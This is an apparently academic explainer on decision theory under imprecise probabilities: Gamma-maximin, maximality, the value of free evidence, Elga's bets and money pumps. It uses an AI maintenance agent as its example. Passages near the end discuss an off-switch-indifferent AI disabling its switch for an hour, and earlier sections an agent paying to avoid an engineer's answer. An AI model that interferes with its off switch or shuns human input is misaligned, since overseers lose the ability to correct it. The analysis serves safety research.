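Good's proof holds for each distribution separately. If A has a probability of 0.9, the best plan is to bet after seeing "A" and decline after seeing "not A", which is worth $40.50. If A has a probability of 0.1, the opposite plan is worth $40.50. The proof fails for the agent as a whole because it assumes that the agent uses the same single distribution to evaluate the plan and to make the later choice. Bradley and Steele compare this to a committee whose members would each like to learn if they could make the later decision themselves. They all prefer not to learn if they know that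 the committee will settle its disagreements by Gamma-maximin.

The game against nature also illustrates the problem. If the agent commits to a plan before the toss, its opponent must choose one probability for A. If the agent decides after the toss, the opponent can choose a low probability when "A" comes up and a high one when "not A" does, even though no single distribution in the credal set is that unfavourable in both cases.

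### Seidenfeld's sequential example

Teddy Seidenfeld devised a problem in which Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility disagree about whether to learn. The maintenance agent's two repairs can serve as its bets A and B, worth p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of the fault and again lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

The agent can buy a ticket now for 0.40. A fair coin then determines whether the ticket becomes bet A or bet B. The ticket is worth 0.5 at every p, so buying it gains 0.10. Alternatively, the agent can wait until the coin lands and then choose among three options: bet A for 0.35, bet B for 0.35, or a sure 0.05.

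A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the later choice. Once the coin has landed, each bet could be worth as little as 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, so Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.05. Waiting is therefore worth 0.05, less than the 0.10 from buying now, so the agent refuses to see the coin. Yet if it had waited, it could have paid 0.05 less for whichever bet the coin picked. The coin carries no information about the fault, but seeing it reveals which bet the ticket has become, and this dilates the ticket's chance of winning from 0.5 to the range 0.25 to 0.75.

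E-admissibility rules out the sure 0.05 after the coin lands, because one of the bets is worth at least 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 whatever p is. Under every distribution, an agent that waits and then buys the better bet gains at least 0.15, compared with 0.10 for buying now. On this analysis, E-admissibility requires the agent to wait.

Bradley and Steele object to part of Seidenfeld's reasoning about such problems, because no single distribution determines the later choice. E-admissibility permits both bets, so the agent might buy bet A even if p is 0.25, which would lose 0.10 on average. An agent that picks between the bets at random gains exactly 0.15, so an agent can count on that gain only if it picks no worse than chance. Bradley and Steele think the rule should allow for every permitted later choice, in which case E-admissibility permits both waiting and buying now.

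Maximality permits the sure 0.05 even after the coin has landed, because neither bet beats it throughout the range. At the start, waiting could lead either to a gain of only 0.05 or to the better bet. Maximality therefore permits the agent to refuse the information but does not require it to. Interval dominance gives the same result.

| Rule | Permitted after the coin lands | Verdict at the start |
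|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | The sure 0.05 | Must buy now |
| E-admissibility, if each distribution would make the later choice | Either bet | Must wait |
| E-admissibility, if any permitted choice might follow | Either bet | May wait or buy now |
| Maximality and interval dominance | Either bet or the sure 0.05 | May wait or buy now |

These verdicts depend on which options the agent will have later. If the agent can toss a second coin to choose between the bets, and will stick to the result, it can guarantee an expected gain of 0.15. Gamma-maximin then favours waiting, and maximality rules out the sure 0.05. But if the agent can buy only the bet that the first coin picked, a second coin does not help. Gamma-maximin still rejects waiting, and E-admissibility now permits the sure 0.05, because it is the better of the two remaining options at one end of the range.

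### Permission to refuse, but no obligation

Bradley and Steele start from three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise probabilities are rational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They keep the last two and weaken the first, so that a rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require it.

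Their main theorem is that maximality meets this weaker standard. Take any distribution P in the credal set. After each possible finding, maximality permits the option that is best under P, so an agent that learns first might always choose that option. By Good's theorem, doing so is worth at least as much under P as deciding without learning. Learning is therefore not sure to be worse under any distribution in the set, and maximality always permits it. The same argument covers E-admissibility and extends to interval dominance, which permits every option that maximality does.

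Gamma-maximin fails even the weaker standard, and Bradley and Steele trace the failure to its violation of independence. In the earlier example, the agent preferred bet d on its own, but preferred bet c when a die added an extra prize on even rolls, because the lower expectation was then £3 with c and £1 with d. If the agent can see the die before choosing, it will choose d on an odd roll, when only the original bets remain, and its choice makes no difference on an even roll. Before the roll, looking therefore has the same lower expectation as choosing d, £1 instead of £3, so the agent would pay almost £2 not to look.

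This argument requires the agent's preferences to reverse, so that it strictly prefers one bet alone but strictly prefers the other in combination. Interval dominance also violates independence, but it never reverses a strict preference in this way, so it can avoid Gamma-maximin's problem.

Bradley and Steele conclude that no plausible rule does better than maximality here. They assume that the agent is a sophisticated chooser and updates every distribution by conditioning. Even under these assumptions, maximality only permits the agent to accept free evidence, which is a weak guarantee for a developer. The agent could pay to avoid evidence every time such a case arose without breaking the rule. Whether it does depends on how it picks among permitted options, which maximality does not specify.

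### Replies in defence of credal sets

Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* discusses several attempts to save the principle that free evidence is worth having, including one the philosopher Nilanjan Das published in 2023. Das traces the conflict to what he calls unreflective inquiry, in which an agent revises its beliefs by a method that violates a weak reflection principle. Reflection principles require an agent's present opinions to fit the opinions it expects to hold later. In an unreflective inquiry, norms that judge each choice only by the agent's state at that moment can make it irrational to gather free evidence. Das instead proposes a norm that applies across time, under which the evidence keeps its value. On this account, the problem comes from how the agent makes its later choices rather than from credal sets.

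Molinari instead asks whether the agent treats its better-informed self as an authority. White had argued that it cannot. Before Jack's toss, the agent knows that its later range for heads will be 0 to 1, so if it trusted its later self, it should apparently adopt that range now. But the coin is fair, so the right probability for heads now is obviously 0.5.

Molinari (2024) replies in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* that an agent can trust an expert without copying the expert's range for a single event. The paper defends Identity Reflection, which compares whole credal sets. Under this principle, if the agent supposes that its later credal set will be a particular set, its opinions under that supposition should be the same set. The agent in the example of Jack's coin satisfies this principle. It will end up with one of two credal sets. In one, heads has the same probability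 as A, and in the other it has the same probability as not-A. Both give heads a range of 0 to 1, so learning that range alone tells the agent nothing. Learning the whole set reveals which side came up, and the agent's opinions change to match. Molinari proves that an agent satisfies Identity Reflection if it updates by conditioning on whichever of several exclusive possibilities turns out to be true.

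The philosopher Sarah Moss worried that an agent could rarely use a principle that refers to its entire future credal set. She proposed a principle about single events, which Molinari modifies slightly. If the agent supposes that its later range for an event will be S, its present range under that supposition should lie within S. Jack's coin passes this test because 0.5 lies between 0 and 1. The earlier Molinari paper also defends two principles called Strong and Weak Total Trust. Strong Total Trust is less demanding than Identity Reflection and allows an agent to trust an expert who is unsure whether its own opinions are the right ones to trust.

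These results answer White's objection, but they concern beliefs. "Deference" here means treating someone's opinions as authoritative, not handing over a decision. An agent using Gamma-maximin can satisfy Identity Reflection and still pay not to see Jack's coin. Molinari accepts that this is a weaker sense of valuing evidence, and it gives little assurance that the agent will ask questions.

Ye's own reply affects what the agent does. More evidence is always at least as good for an agent that is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand, because evidence adds plans. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two plans without a forecast, to take it or to leave it. With a forecast they have four, the original two plus two in which the choice depends on what the forecast predicts. Ye extends the argument to rules that return several options, provided adding options to a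 menu never makes a previously rejected option permissible.

In Seidenfeld's problem, a resolute agent using Gamma-maximin waits, buys bet A after heads and bet B after tails, and gains 0.15. More generally, instead of paying a small fee to avoid the evidence and then choosing an option, an agent could accept the evidence, choose the same option whatever it learns, and save the fee. When the agent compares whole plans, Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all rule out paying the fee. Interval dominance may still permit it if the two plans' ranges overlap.

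Ye's principle also applies when an agent can choose whom to ask. A forecast that is right 90% of the time is more informative than one that is right 80% of the time, because adding random errors to the better forecast can reproduce the worse one. A resolute agent should therefore prefer the more accurate of two equally expensive engineers whose answers are related in this way. But in Seidenfeld's problem, a resolute agent has to buy bet A after the coin lands heads, even though the sure 0.05 is now the better choice under its own rule. Ye argues only that resolute agents have no reason to avoid evidence, not that rational agents must be resolute.

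### How much information is worth

A developer may also want to know how much asking a question is worth to an agent. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes two quantities. The first is the value of the information to an agent that follows a particular rule, which is the score of its best plan with the information minus the score of its best option without it. The second is the range of values the information would have for an agent with a single distribution, as that distribution varies over the credal set.

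Gamma-maximin can make an agent give up utility to avoid seeing a coin toss, but it can also make the agent give up more for a diagnosis than any distribution in its credal set would justify. Suppose again that a wrong repair has a utility of −1, so that each repair has a lower expectation of −0.5. With a perfect diagnosis, the agent always gets 1. If its only options are the two repairs, Gamma-maximin values the diagnosis at 1.5, whereas an agent with a single distribution from that set would value it at between 0.5 and 1, with the maximum at p = 0.5. The excess disappears if the agent can toss a coin to choose the repair, since that guarantees an expected utility of 0 and reduces the value of the diagnosis to 1.

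The paper applies both measures to a medical model that compares standard care with a treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy. The credal set contains twelve distributions, each based on a different combination of evidence sources, and all the averages between them. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the reference distribution, between £84 and £514 across the set, and about £189 under Gamma-maximin. It is worth no more than £349 under any of the twelve original distributions. The maximum of £514 occurs at an average of two of them, where the treatments are equally good, so an analyst who checked only the twelve would miss it. If research costs £250 per patient, whether it is worthwhile depends on which distribution the analyst picks.

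Under E-admissibility and maximality, the expected value of later choices depends on how the agent picks among the options its rule permits. In Seidenfeld's problem, maximality allows later choices whose expected value ranges from −0.10 to 0.40.

For Gamma-maximin, the paper proves that information never has negative value if the agent's available plans include ignoring it. This result assumes that the agent evaluates whole plans in advance. An agent about to see Jack's coin could plan to bet regardless of how the coin lands, and that plan is worth $5. A sophisticated chooser cannot rely on following that plan, because Gamma-maximin will select a different option after the toss. The agent must be able to stick to a decision to ignore the evidence, not just be free to make one.

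If the agent must respond to what it learns, information can have negative value even if the agent fixes its plan in advance. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 0. A risky action gains 1 if a signal matches a hidden state and loses 1 if it does not, and the agent doesn't know whether the signal always matches or never does. If the agent has to take the risky action after one signal and the safe action after the other, its plan has a lower expectation of −0.5, whereas always taking the safe action would be worth 0. An agent that hands a decision to a human is in a similar position, since it has agreed to act on her answer even if it would rather ignore it.

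### When the information comes from a human

The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent expects to benefit from what the human knows. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why this assumption may fail. The agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but be uncertain that it will learn the human's actual preferences.

An ambiguous reply illustrates both problems. Suppose restarting a pump is worth 1 if it is safe and −1 if it is not, and the agent knows that it is safe with probability 0.6. Restarting then has an expected value of 0.2, and leaving the pump off is worth 0. An engineer knows whether a restart is safe. The agent can ask her, "Do you mind if I restart the pump?", and she will answer only "yes" or "no". "Yes" might mean "go ahead" or "yes, I mind", and "no" will mean the opposite of whatever "yes" means. Let r be the probability that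 "yes" means "go ahead", and suppose that r does not depend on whether a restart is safe.

If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, either answer dilates the agent's probability that a restart is safe from exactly 0.6 to a range of about 0.14 to 0.93. Restarting could then have an expected value as low as −0.71, so an agent using Gamma-maximin would leave the pump off whatever she said. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and restarts the pump without asking. It would even give up almost 0.2 to avoid hearing from her, although she knows the answer. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both asking and not asking.

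Uncertainty about what the human means can make her answer worthless even to an agent with a single distribution. If r is exactly 0.55, the agent will restart the pump after either reply, because neither reduces the probability of safety below one half. Good's theorem still holds, but the answer has no value, so the agent should not ask if asking has any downside. If r is 0.8, the reply doubles the agent's expected utility, from 0.2 to 0.4.

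Giving the engineer control of the restart button avoids the ambiguity. She restarts the pump if it is safe and leaves it off otherwise, so deferring is worth 0.6 under every distribution, and all four rules require it. Dilation did harm only because the agent kept the final decision and had to interpret her reply. Deferring removes that choice, as long as the agent does not take the decision back after seeing what she does. A clearer question, such as "Is it safe to restart the pump?", would also work if the agent could be sure how to interpret the answer.

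Ye also cites other work in which Neth argues that free evidence can lose its value for agents that are unsure whether they will update their beliefs rationally. An AI agent that has misread such replies before could have good reason for that doubt. Giving the engineer the button would help too, because the outcome would no longer depend on how the agent updates.

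## Sure losses, missed sure gains and money pumps

An agent that pays to avoid information gives up expected utility, but may still do well if it is lucky. Other mistakes leave an agent worse off than it could have been, whatever happens, and anyone can recognise them without knowing any probabilities. A sure loss is a combination of accepted bets that loses whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. A missed sure gain is a combination of refused bets that would have gained whatever happened. A money pump is a series of swaps that leaves the agent with a worse version of what it started with. A decision rule may force an agent into one of these or only permit it, and this is the main difference between Gamma-maximin and the other three rules.

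### Bets that add up to a sure loss

Suppose the probability p of some claim H is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. An agent using Gamma-maximin will pay less than 0.10 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, and less than 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is false. If it buys both, it pays less than 0.30 for a sure 1. If it sells both, it asks for more than 0.80 for the first and more than 0.90 for the second, so it collects over 1.70 and pays out exactly 1. The gap between its buying and selling prices protects it from a sure loss in both cases.

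Teddy Seidenfeld gives a short proof that this protection is general. Gamma-maximin strictly favours a bet over doing nothing only if the bet's lower expectation is above zero. Each such bet therefore has a positive expected value under every distribution in the credal set, and so does the sum of any list of them. A combination that lost in every state would have a negative expected value, so the bets cannot add up to a sure loss.

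The same proof covers any bet the other rules require. When refusing is worth 0, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance require a bet only if its lower expectation is above zero, so none of them can force an agent into a sure loss this way. But they permit any bet whose upper expectation is at least zero, and the proof does not cover those bets.

The protection can also fail when the agent learns between bets, because the proof assumes a fixed credal set. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if Jack's painted coin lands heads. Before the toss it is worth exactly 0.50, so a myopic agent using Gamma-maximin buys it for 0.49. Once the agent sees which label faces up, dilation reduces the ticket's lower expectation to 0, so the agent sells it for 0.01. The agent loses 0.48 whichever label comes up, even though each trade was strictly better under Gamma-maximin when the agent made it. A sophisticated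 chooser that foresees the second offer does not buy the ticket, and a resolute chooser buys and keeps it. The other three rules permit the sale but do not require it.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument for precise probabilities concerns a missed sure gain. A bookmaker offers an agent two bets on H, one immediately after the other.

| | H true | H false | Expected value | Range if p is 0.1 to 0.8 |
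|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. Elga assumes that the agent knows in advance that both are coming, does not change its mind about H in between, and values every dollar equally. It need not accept both, since an agent that is confident of H expects to do better with B alone. But accepting both leaves the agent 5 better off than refusing both, whether or not H is true, and it can work this out before it starts. Elga admits that he has no further argument for this premise. He asks readers to picture someone turning down both bets and to agree that this person has made a mistake.

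The second premise is that an agent with a single probability never makes this mistake. It accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and every p satisfies at least one of these conditions.

The last premise is that no acceptable rule for ranges of probability guarantees the same. Elga considers three families of rules. Permissive rules, such as E-admissibility, let the agent refuse A because p might be 0.8, and then refuse B because p might be 0.1. Isaac Levi knew his theory allowed this and accepted it. He thought requiring an agent to keep to one distribution across separate choices would make its judgments too rigid.

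Strict rules turn the range back into a single number. The midpoint rule, for example, treats a range of 0.1 to 0.8 as 0.45, so the agent accepts both bets. But the agent must then also value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. It is hard to see how evidence too weak to justify a precise probability could justify such a precise price.

Global rules make the agent's later choices depend on its earlier ones, and Elga discusses three versions:

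- In the narrowing version, refusing A removes every distribution that favoured A. This leaves a range of 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent must accept B. Elga objects that a choice is not evidence. Someone who puts on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket should not become more confident that it will rain.
- In the planning version, the agent's beliefs stay the same, but when it refuses A it also forms a plan to accept B, and then follows the plan.
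- In the sequence version, each refusal is acceptable on its own, but refusing A and then B is not.

Elga objects to the last two for the same reason. Sally cares only about money. In one situation she has just refused A and can now take B, and in another she was only ever offered B. Her beliefs and the payoffs from accepting or refusing B are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in the first situation and leave it optional in the second. He thinks a rule against breaking plans is arbitrary if no further reason supports it.

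### How Gamma-maximin escapes

In 2010, Elga listed Gamma-maximin among the rules that can permit an agent to refuse both bets. Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), withdrew this claim after objections from Seidenfeld and from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He had overlooked what happens when the agent is a sophisticated chooser. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works out the lower expectations for the range from 0.1 to 0.8:

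| | Then accept B | Then refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

If the agent accepts A, it will also accept B, because 5 is more than −5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B, because 0 is more than −7.5. Its first choice is therefore between a sure 5 and nothing, so it accepts A and then B.

This agent treats B differently depending on whether it accepted A, which looks like the behaviour Elga criticised in Sally's case. Mahtani replies that the two situations differ in something the agent cares about. Accepting B alone has a lower expectation of −7.5, while accepting B after A guarantees a profit.

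Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the escape works for any range. Let a be the lowest probability of H in the range. If a is above 0.4, the lower expectation of B is positive, so an agent that has refused A will accept B. If a is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0, whether or not the agent then accepts B. Accepting A has a lower expectation of at least 5, because the agent can also accept B, so the agent accepts A.

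The proof requires the agent to know its own credal set and remember its first choice. The agent must also be certain that it will follow Gamma-maximin at the second choice and that its opinion about H will not change. Without this foresight, Gamma-maximin does worse than the permissive rules. It forces a myopic agent, which judges each bet on its own, to miss a sure gain by refusing A, which could be worth −5, and then B, which could be worth −7.5. The same happens to a sophisticated agent that does not expect to be offered B.

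The other three rules can still miss the sure gain, even with foresight. Chandler shows that E-admissibility can permit refusing both bets, so maximality and interval dominance can too. In the example here, A is worth −5 if p is 0.8, so refusing it is best under that distribution if the agent is equally likely to accept B whether or not it accepts A. Refusing B is then best if p is 0.1.

A participant in a 2026 EA Forum discussion of Elga's paper suggests that an agent that knows both bets are coming should treat them as one choice among four packages. All four rules then exclude the package "neither", because it yields 0 while "both" yields 5 under every distribution. But this helps only a resolute chooser. Once the agent has refused A, the package "both" is no longer available, and maximality and E-admissibility do not require the agent to accept B.

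Interval dominance rules out refusing both bets only because refusing both and accepting both each have a fixed value. Suppose the agent also holds a ticket that pays 10 if H is true. The expected value of its holdings then ranges from 1 to 8 if it refuses both bets, and from 6 to 13 if it accepts both. These ranges overlap, so even a resolute agent following interval dominance may turn down the sure gain of 5.

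### The same bets in reverse

Now suppose the bookmaker offers the other side of each bet. Reversed A wins 10 if H is true and loses 15 otherwise, so it is worth between −12.5 and 5. Reversed B loses 15 if H is true and wins 10 otherwise, so it is worth between −10 and 7.5. An agent that takes both bets loses 5 whether or not H is true.

An agent using gamma-maximin refuses both bets. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit an agent to accept each one alone, since each has a positive expected value under some distribution. The agent can still end up with a sure loss even if it takes its current holdings into account. After it accepts reversed A, adding reversed B guarantees a loss of 5, but keeping reversed A alone could be worth −12.5, so the three rules still permit it to add reversed B.

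None of these rules requires the agent to accept either bet, so whether it loses depends on how it picks among permitted options. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each bet accepts both a quarter of the time, and loses 2.5 on average whatever p is. An agent that takes the first permitted option on a fixed list loses 5 every time if "accept" comes before "refuse". A bookmaker who discovers such a habit can exploit it repeatedly. An agent that always breaks ties with the same distribution from its credal set never accepts both bets, because the pair has a negative value under that distribution. But it then bets exactly as if it had a single probability, so Elga's complaint about strict rules applies to it too.

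Asking a human whenever the rule leaves the choice open does not necessarily help either. If one manager sees only reversed A and another sees only reversed B, each could reasonably approve that bet. The person who decides has to see both bets, or at least a record of what the agent has already accepted.

A simple safeguard is to accept a bet only if its lower expectation is positive. Seidenfeld's proof then applies to every bet the agent accepts, so these bets cannot add up to a sure loss as long as the agent's credal set stays fixed. For a single yes-or-no bet, this rule is the same as following Gamma-maximin and refusing ties.

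The drawback is that the agent misses sure gains. It refuses both of Elga's original bets when it judges them one at a time. It also refuses some very attractive single bets. If p were between 0.39 and 0.9, the expected value of bet B would range from −0.25 to 12.5, but the agent would still turn it down. The agent can recover the sure 5 if it also evaluates the offers it knows are coming as a package, since A and B together have a lower expectation of 5. This helps only when the agent knows about the later offer and can count on itself to accept it.

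### Does a rational agent have to accept one of the bets?

Chandler also questions Elga's main premise, which does not follow from the principle that an agent should never choose an option when another is better in every state. The agent never chooses between accepting both A and B and accepting neither. It first chooses whether to accept A, and then whether to add B to whatever it already has. Each refusal can satisfy the principle even though refusing both leads to a worse result than accepting both. Elga therefore needs a separate reason to judge the sequence as a whole, and he does not provide one.

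*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley, 2019) describes their position as the view that a theory may permit a sure loss but should not require one. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard in all the examples so far. The standard seems reasonable for a person who would notice the sure loss and avoid it. It is less reassuring for a software agent that picks among permitted options by habit, for the same reason that the reversed bets are dangerous.

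Mahtani agrees with Elga that refusing both bets would be irrational, but she challenges the argument that Gamma-maximin avoids this. In her example, someone in 2016 gives a probability range of 0.1 to 0.8 to rain in London at midday on New Year's Day 2025. If a ticket that pays $1 for rain costs 45 cents, this person will probably waver. They might buy it at ten o'clock and refuse it at five past, with no new evidence, much as someone might guess either way about whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of people with imprecise probabilities. If she is right, they cannot predict what they will do about B, so they cannot work backwards from that choice.

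Mahtani therefore asks for a rule that leaves behaviour unstable when someone considers a single bet, but makes it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets. Gamma-maximin fails the first requirement, because an agent who follows it always refuses the rain ticket at 45 cents. Of the rules Elga discussed, she thinks only the planning and sequence versions might meet both requirements, and only if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

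This is a good objection to Gamma-maximin as a description of people. It is weaker against a program that calculates lower expectations, because the program can run the same calculation in advance to find out what it will do about B. The objection applies better to a trained model that gives different answers to the same question on different runs.

Three other proposals connect the two choices more closely:

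- Sarah Moss suggests that an agent with a credal set identifies with one of its distributions at a time and acts on that. It may later come to identify with another, but it will rarely do so in the few moments between two bets. No single distribution favours refusing both.
- Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) treats a credal set in the way some philosophers treat vague words. An action is definitely permissible if every distribution permits it and definitely impermissible if none does. Otherwise there is no fact of the matter. Refusing A falls into this last group and so does refusing B, but refusing both is definitely impermissible.
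- Rohan Sud's forward-looking rule tells an agent to avoid a first step that could begin a sequence that is not best under any distribution. Refusing A could lead to refusing both, while accepting A cannot, so the agent has to accept A.

These proposals differ in how much they help an agent when it has to choose. Sud's rule gives a clear instruction, but it fails in a related problem from the economist Peter Hammond, where every first step could begin a bad sequence. Moss's agent can still lose 5 on the reversed bets if it happens to switch from a high probability to a low one between the two bets. Rinard's theory rules out refusing both bets, but an agent offered bet A must still respond even when there is no fact about whether it may refuse.

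### Bradley's counterexample

Bradley argues that all three proposals fail on a version of Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow. Someone will draw a marble, put it back, and draw again. Before either draw, the agent chooses between betting on red or blue for the first draw, and then between "not blue" or "not red" for the second. Each bet pays 1 if it wins.

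The cautious choices are "red" on the first draw and "not red" on the second, because their chances are known. Gamma-maximin requires them, since the lower expectations are 1/3 against 0 on the first draw and 2/3 against 1/3 on the second. The theories of Moss, Rinard and Sud avoid Elga's problem by tying a sequence of choices to a single distribution. They cannot accommodate these two preferences, because no single distribution supports both, as in Ellsberg's original problem.

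An agent that sets b, the chance of drawing blue, at exactly 1/3 could make the same choices because it is indifferent each time. To rule out this explanation, Bradley adds a third choice, between a bet on red and a bet on blue with a slightly larger prize. An agent with b = 1/3 would prefer the blue bet, but someone who dislikes unknown chances would presumably still choose red.

Bradley concedes that a defender of these theories could deny that it is rational to dislike unknown chances, and he has no decisive argument against this reply. But the defender would then give up one of the common reasons for using credal sets. Bradley also notes that people may judge the case differently because it involves two separate draws, whereas both of Elga's bets depend on the same event.

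The two problems also differ in what the agent gives up. An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets gives up a sure gain of 5. In the other problem, choosing "red" and then "not red" has a total expected value of 1 for every b. Choosing "red" and "not blue" is worth 4/3 − b, and choosing "blue" and "not red" is worth 2/3 + b. One of these pairs is worth more than 1 unless b is exactly 1/3, but the agent does not know which, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them also has an expected value of 1.

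Maximality applied to whole plans therefore gives sensible answers in both problems. It forbids refusing both of Elga's bets and permits the cautious choices from the urn. The third choice weakens the case for caution, however. If an agent chooses "red", "not blue" and then the improved blue bet, its second and third bets offset each other, so it does at least as well at every value of b as an agent that chooses "red", "not red" and "red" again.

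### Money pumps and the value of a record

The maintenance agent can fall into a money pump even if no one offers it bets. Suppose it has prepared for repair A, which is worth p, where p is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each change of preparations reduces the value of the repair by 0.02. The agent switches to repair B, which is then worth 0.98 − p, and then switches back to repair A, which is now worth p − 0.04. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the first switch because it is an improvement at p = 0.25, and the second because it is an improvement at p = 0.75. The agent is prepared for repair A again but has lost 0.04, and it may keep switching forever.

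An agent using Gamma-maximin refuses the first switch because it would reduce its lower expectation from 0.25 to 0.23. As long as its credal set stays the same, the agent accepts only swaps that maintain or raise its lower expectation, so it can never end up with an option that is worse than its starting one under every distribution in the set. Any rule that ranks all options by a fixed score gives the same protection.

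Interval dominance is the rule most exposed to money pumps, because the pump does not need an incomparable option in between. The rule permits the agent to exchange repair A directly for the same repair minus 0.02, just as it permitted the worn part as well as the new one.

A sophisticated agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility avoids the money pump if it can predict that it will switch back, because it sees that switching to B would lose it 0.04 and gain it nothing. But if its rule permits both staying with B and switching back, it may not be able to predict which it will do.

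A more reliable remedy is for the agent to keep a record of its past options. It follows maximality, but also refuses any option that is worse, under every distribution, than one it could have had earlier. After switching to repair B, it cannot pay to switch back, because it could have kept repair A and saved 0.04. The record also protects it from the bookmaker. If it refuses Elga's bet A, it must accept B, because taking neither bet is worse than taking both, which it could have done. If it accepts reversed A, it must refuse reversed B.

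Elga's objection about Sally applies to this remedy, since the agent treats bet B differently because of a past choice that does not affect B's payoffs. But the objection concerns what perfect rationality requires. A developer who wants an agent not to waste money has a good enough reason to keep the record.

Sami Petersen has proved that an agent with incomplete preferences never ends up with a plan strictly worse than another it could have followed, provided it looks ahead and follows a particular rule. The rule permits a plan if it is maximal among those still available and no plan available earlier was strictly better. The result holds for resolute and sophisticated choosers. It also holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Working backwards without a record of the plans available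 earlier does not guarantee the result.

For trees with chance events, Petersen's proof uses a single probability distribution and several utility functions, so it covers an agent that is unsure how to compare outcomes. It does not directly cover an agent whose credal set dilates as it learns. This limit does not affect the examples with bets and repairs, because the agent learns nothing between its choices.

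Keeping a record has a drawback of its own, which can affect deferral. Suppose the agent could defer to an engineer for a value of 0.5, but begins repair A instead. An hour later, deferring would be worth only 0.45 because of the delay. Maximality alone would permit the agent to defer, but under the record-keeping rule it can't, because it could have had 0.5 earlier, so it has to finish the repair. This changes if a warning light comes on in the meantime, because starting the repair and deferring only if the light comes on was a separate plan, which may have been permissible all along.

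This is an instance of a general worry called trammelling. As the record grows, it may close off so many options that the agent ends up acting as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replies by distinguishing what a rule permits from what the agent happens to do. An agent that knows its whole decision tree may choose any permitted plan at the start, and following that plan does not mean the agent prefers it to the others. If unexpected options appear later, the record can restrict the agent further, but Petersen proves a limit to this. If the options divide into groups, with every option comparable to those in its own group and to no others, at least one option from each group always remains open.

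Credal sets do not generally divide options into groups in which two options are comparable exactly when they share a group. Repair A and deferring at a value of 0.5 are both better than deferring at 0.2, so all three would have to be in the same group. Yet the agent cannot compare repair A with deferring at 0.5. Petersen's limit therefore does not apply to the maintenance agent, and we cannot assume that its freedom to defer will survive a long series of choices.

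Critics also doubt that it is enough for several plans to be permissible at the start. If an agent cannot compare A with B, but knows that it could later trade B for an improved version of A, it will reliably choose B over A at the first step. The critics are concerned with proposals to make an AI system safe to shut down by giving it no preference about whether someone presses its off switch. Such a system might interfere with the switch temporarily on its way to a better outcome. Petersen replies that the agent may still end up with either B or the improved A, so it has no reason to favour one over the other. That answers the worry about final outcomes, but with an off switch the intermediate steps matter too. A permissible plan that disables the switch for an hour could do serious harm, even if other permissible plans left the switch alone.

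The table below assumes that the credal set stays fixed and that sophisticated and resolute choosers know which offers are coming. "Possible" means that the rule permits the mistake without requiring it.

| Rule | Kind of chooser | Sure loss | Missed sure gain | Money pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Myopic | No | Forced in Elga's example | No |
| Gamma-maximin | Sophisticated or resolute | No | No | No |
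| Maximality or E-admissibility | Myopic | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Sophisticated | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless it predicts the switch back |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Resolute | No | No | No |
| Interval dominance | Myopic or sophisticated | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Interval dominance | Resolute | Possible if it has other uncertain holdings | Possible if it has other uncertain holdings | Possible |
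| Maximality with a record of past options | Sophisticated or resolute | No | No | No |

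## Plans, backward induction and consistency over time

A record of past options protects an agent whose credal set stays fixed. If the agent learns something between choices, the result also depends on whether it evaluates whole plans or single steps. Both methods lead to the same choices under a single probability distribution, but they can lead to different choices under a credal set. An agent may then act early to prevent itself from making a later decision.

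### Whole plans and single steps

In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) distinguish two kinds of solution to a decision tree. A normal-form solution is a set of complete plans, and the agent picks one at the start and carries it out. An extensive-form solution is a set of permitted actions at each choice node, and the agent picks among them only when it reaches that node.

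Suppose the maintenance agent has to deal with a stopped machine. Reliable records show that fault E causes 70% of such stops, so repair A works with probability 0.7. The agent can carry out the repair now, with a loss of 0.05 because the factory is busy, or wait an hour. By then a new sensor will have either lit up or stayed dark, each with probability 0.5, but nobody knows how its readings relate to the fault. After the reading, the agent can carry out repair A without the loss or defer to an engineer, which is worth 0.5. The problem adapts an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011).

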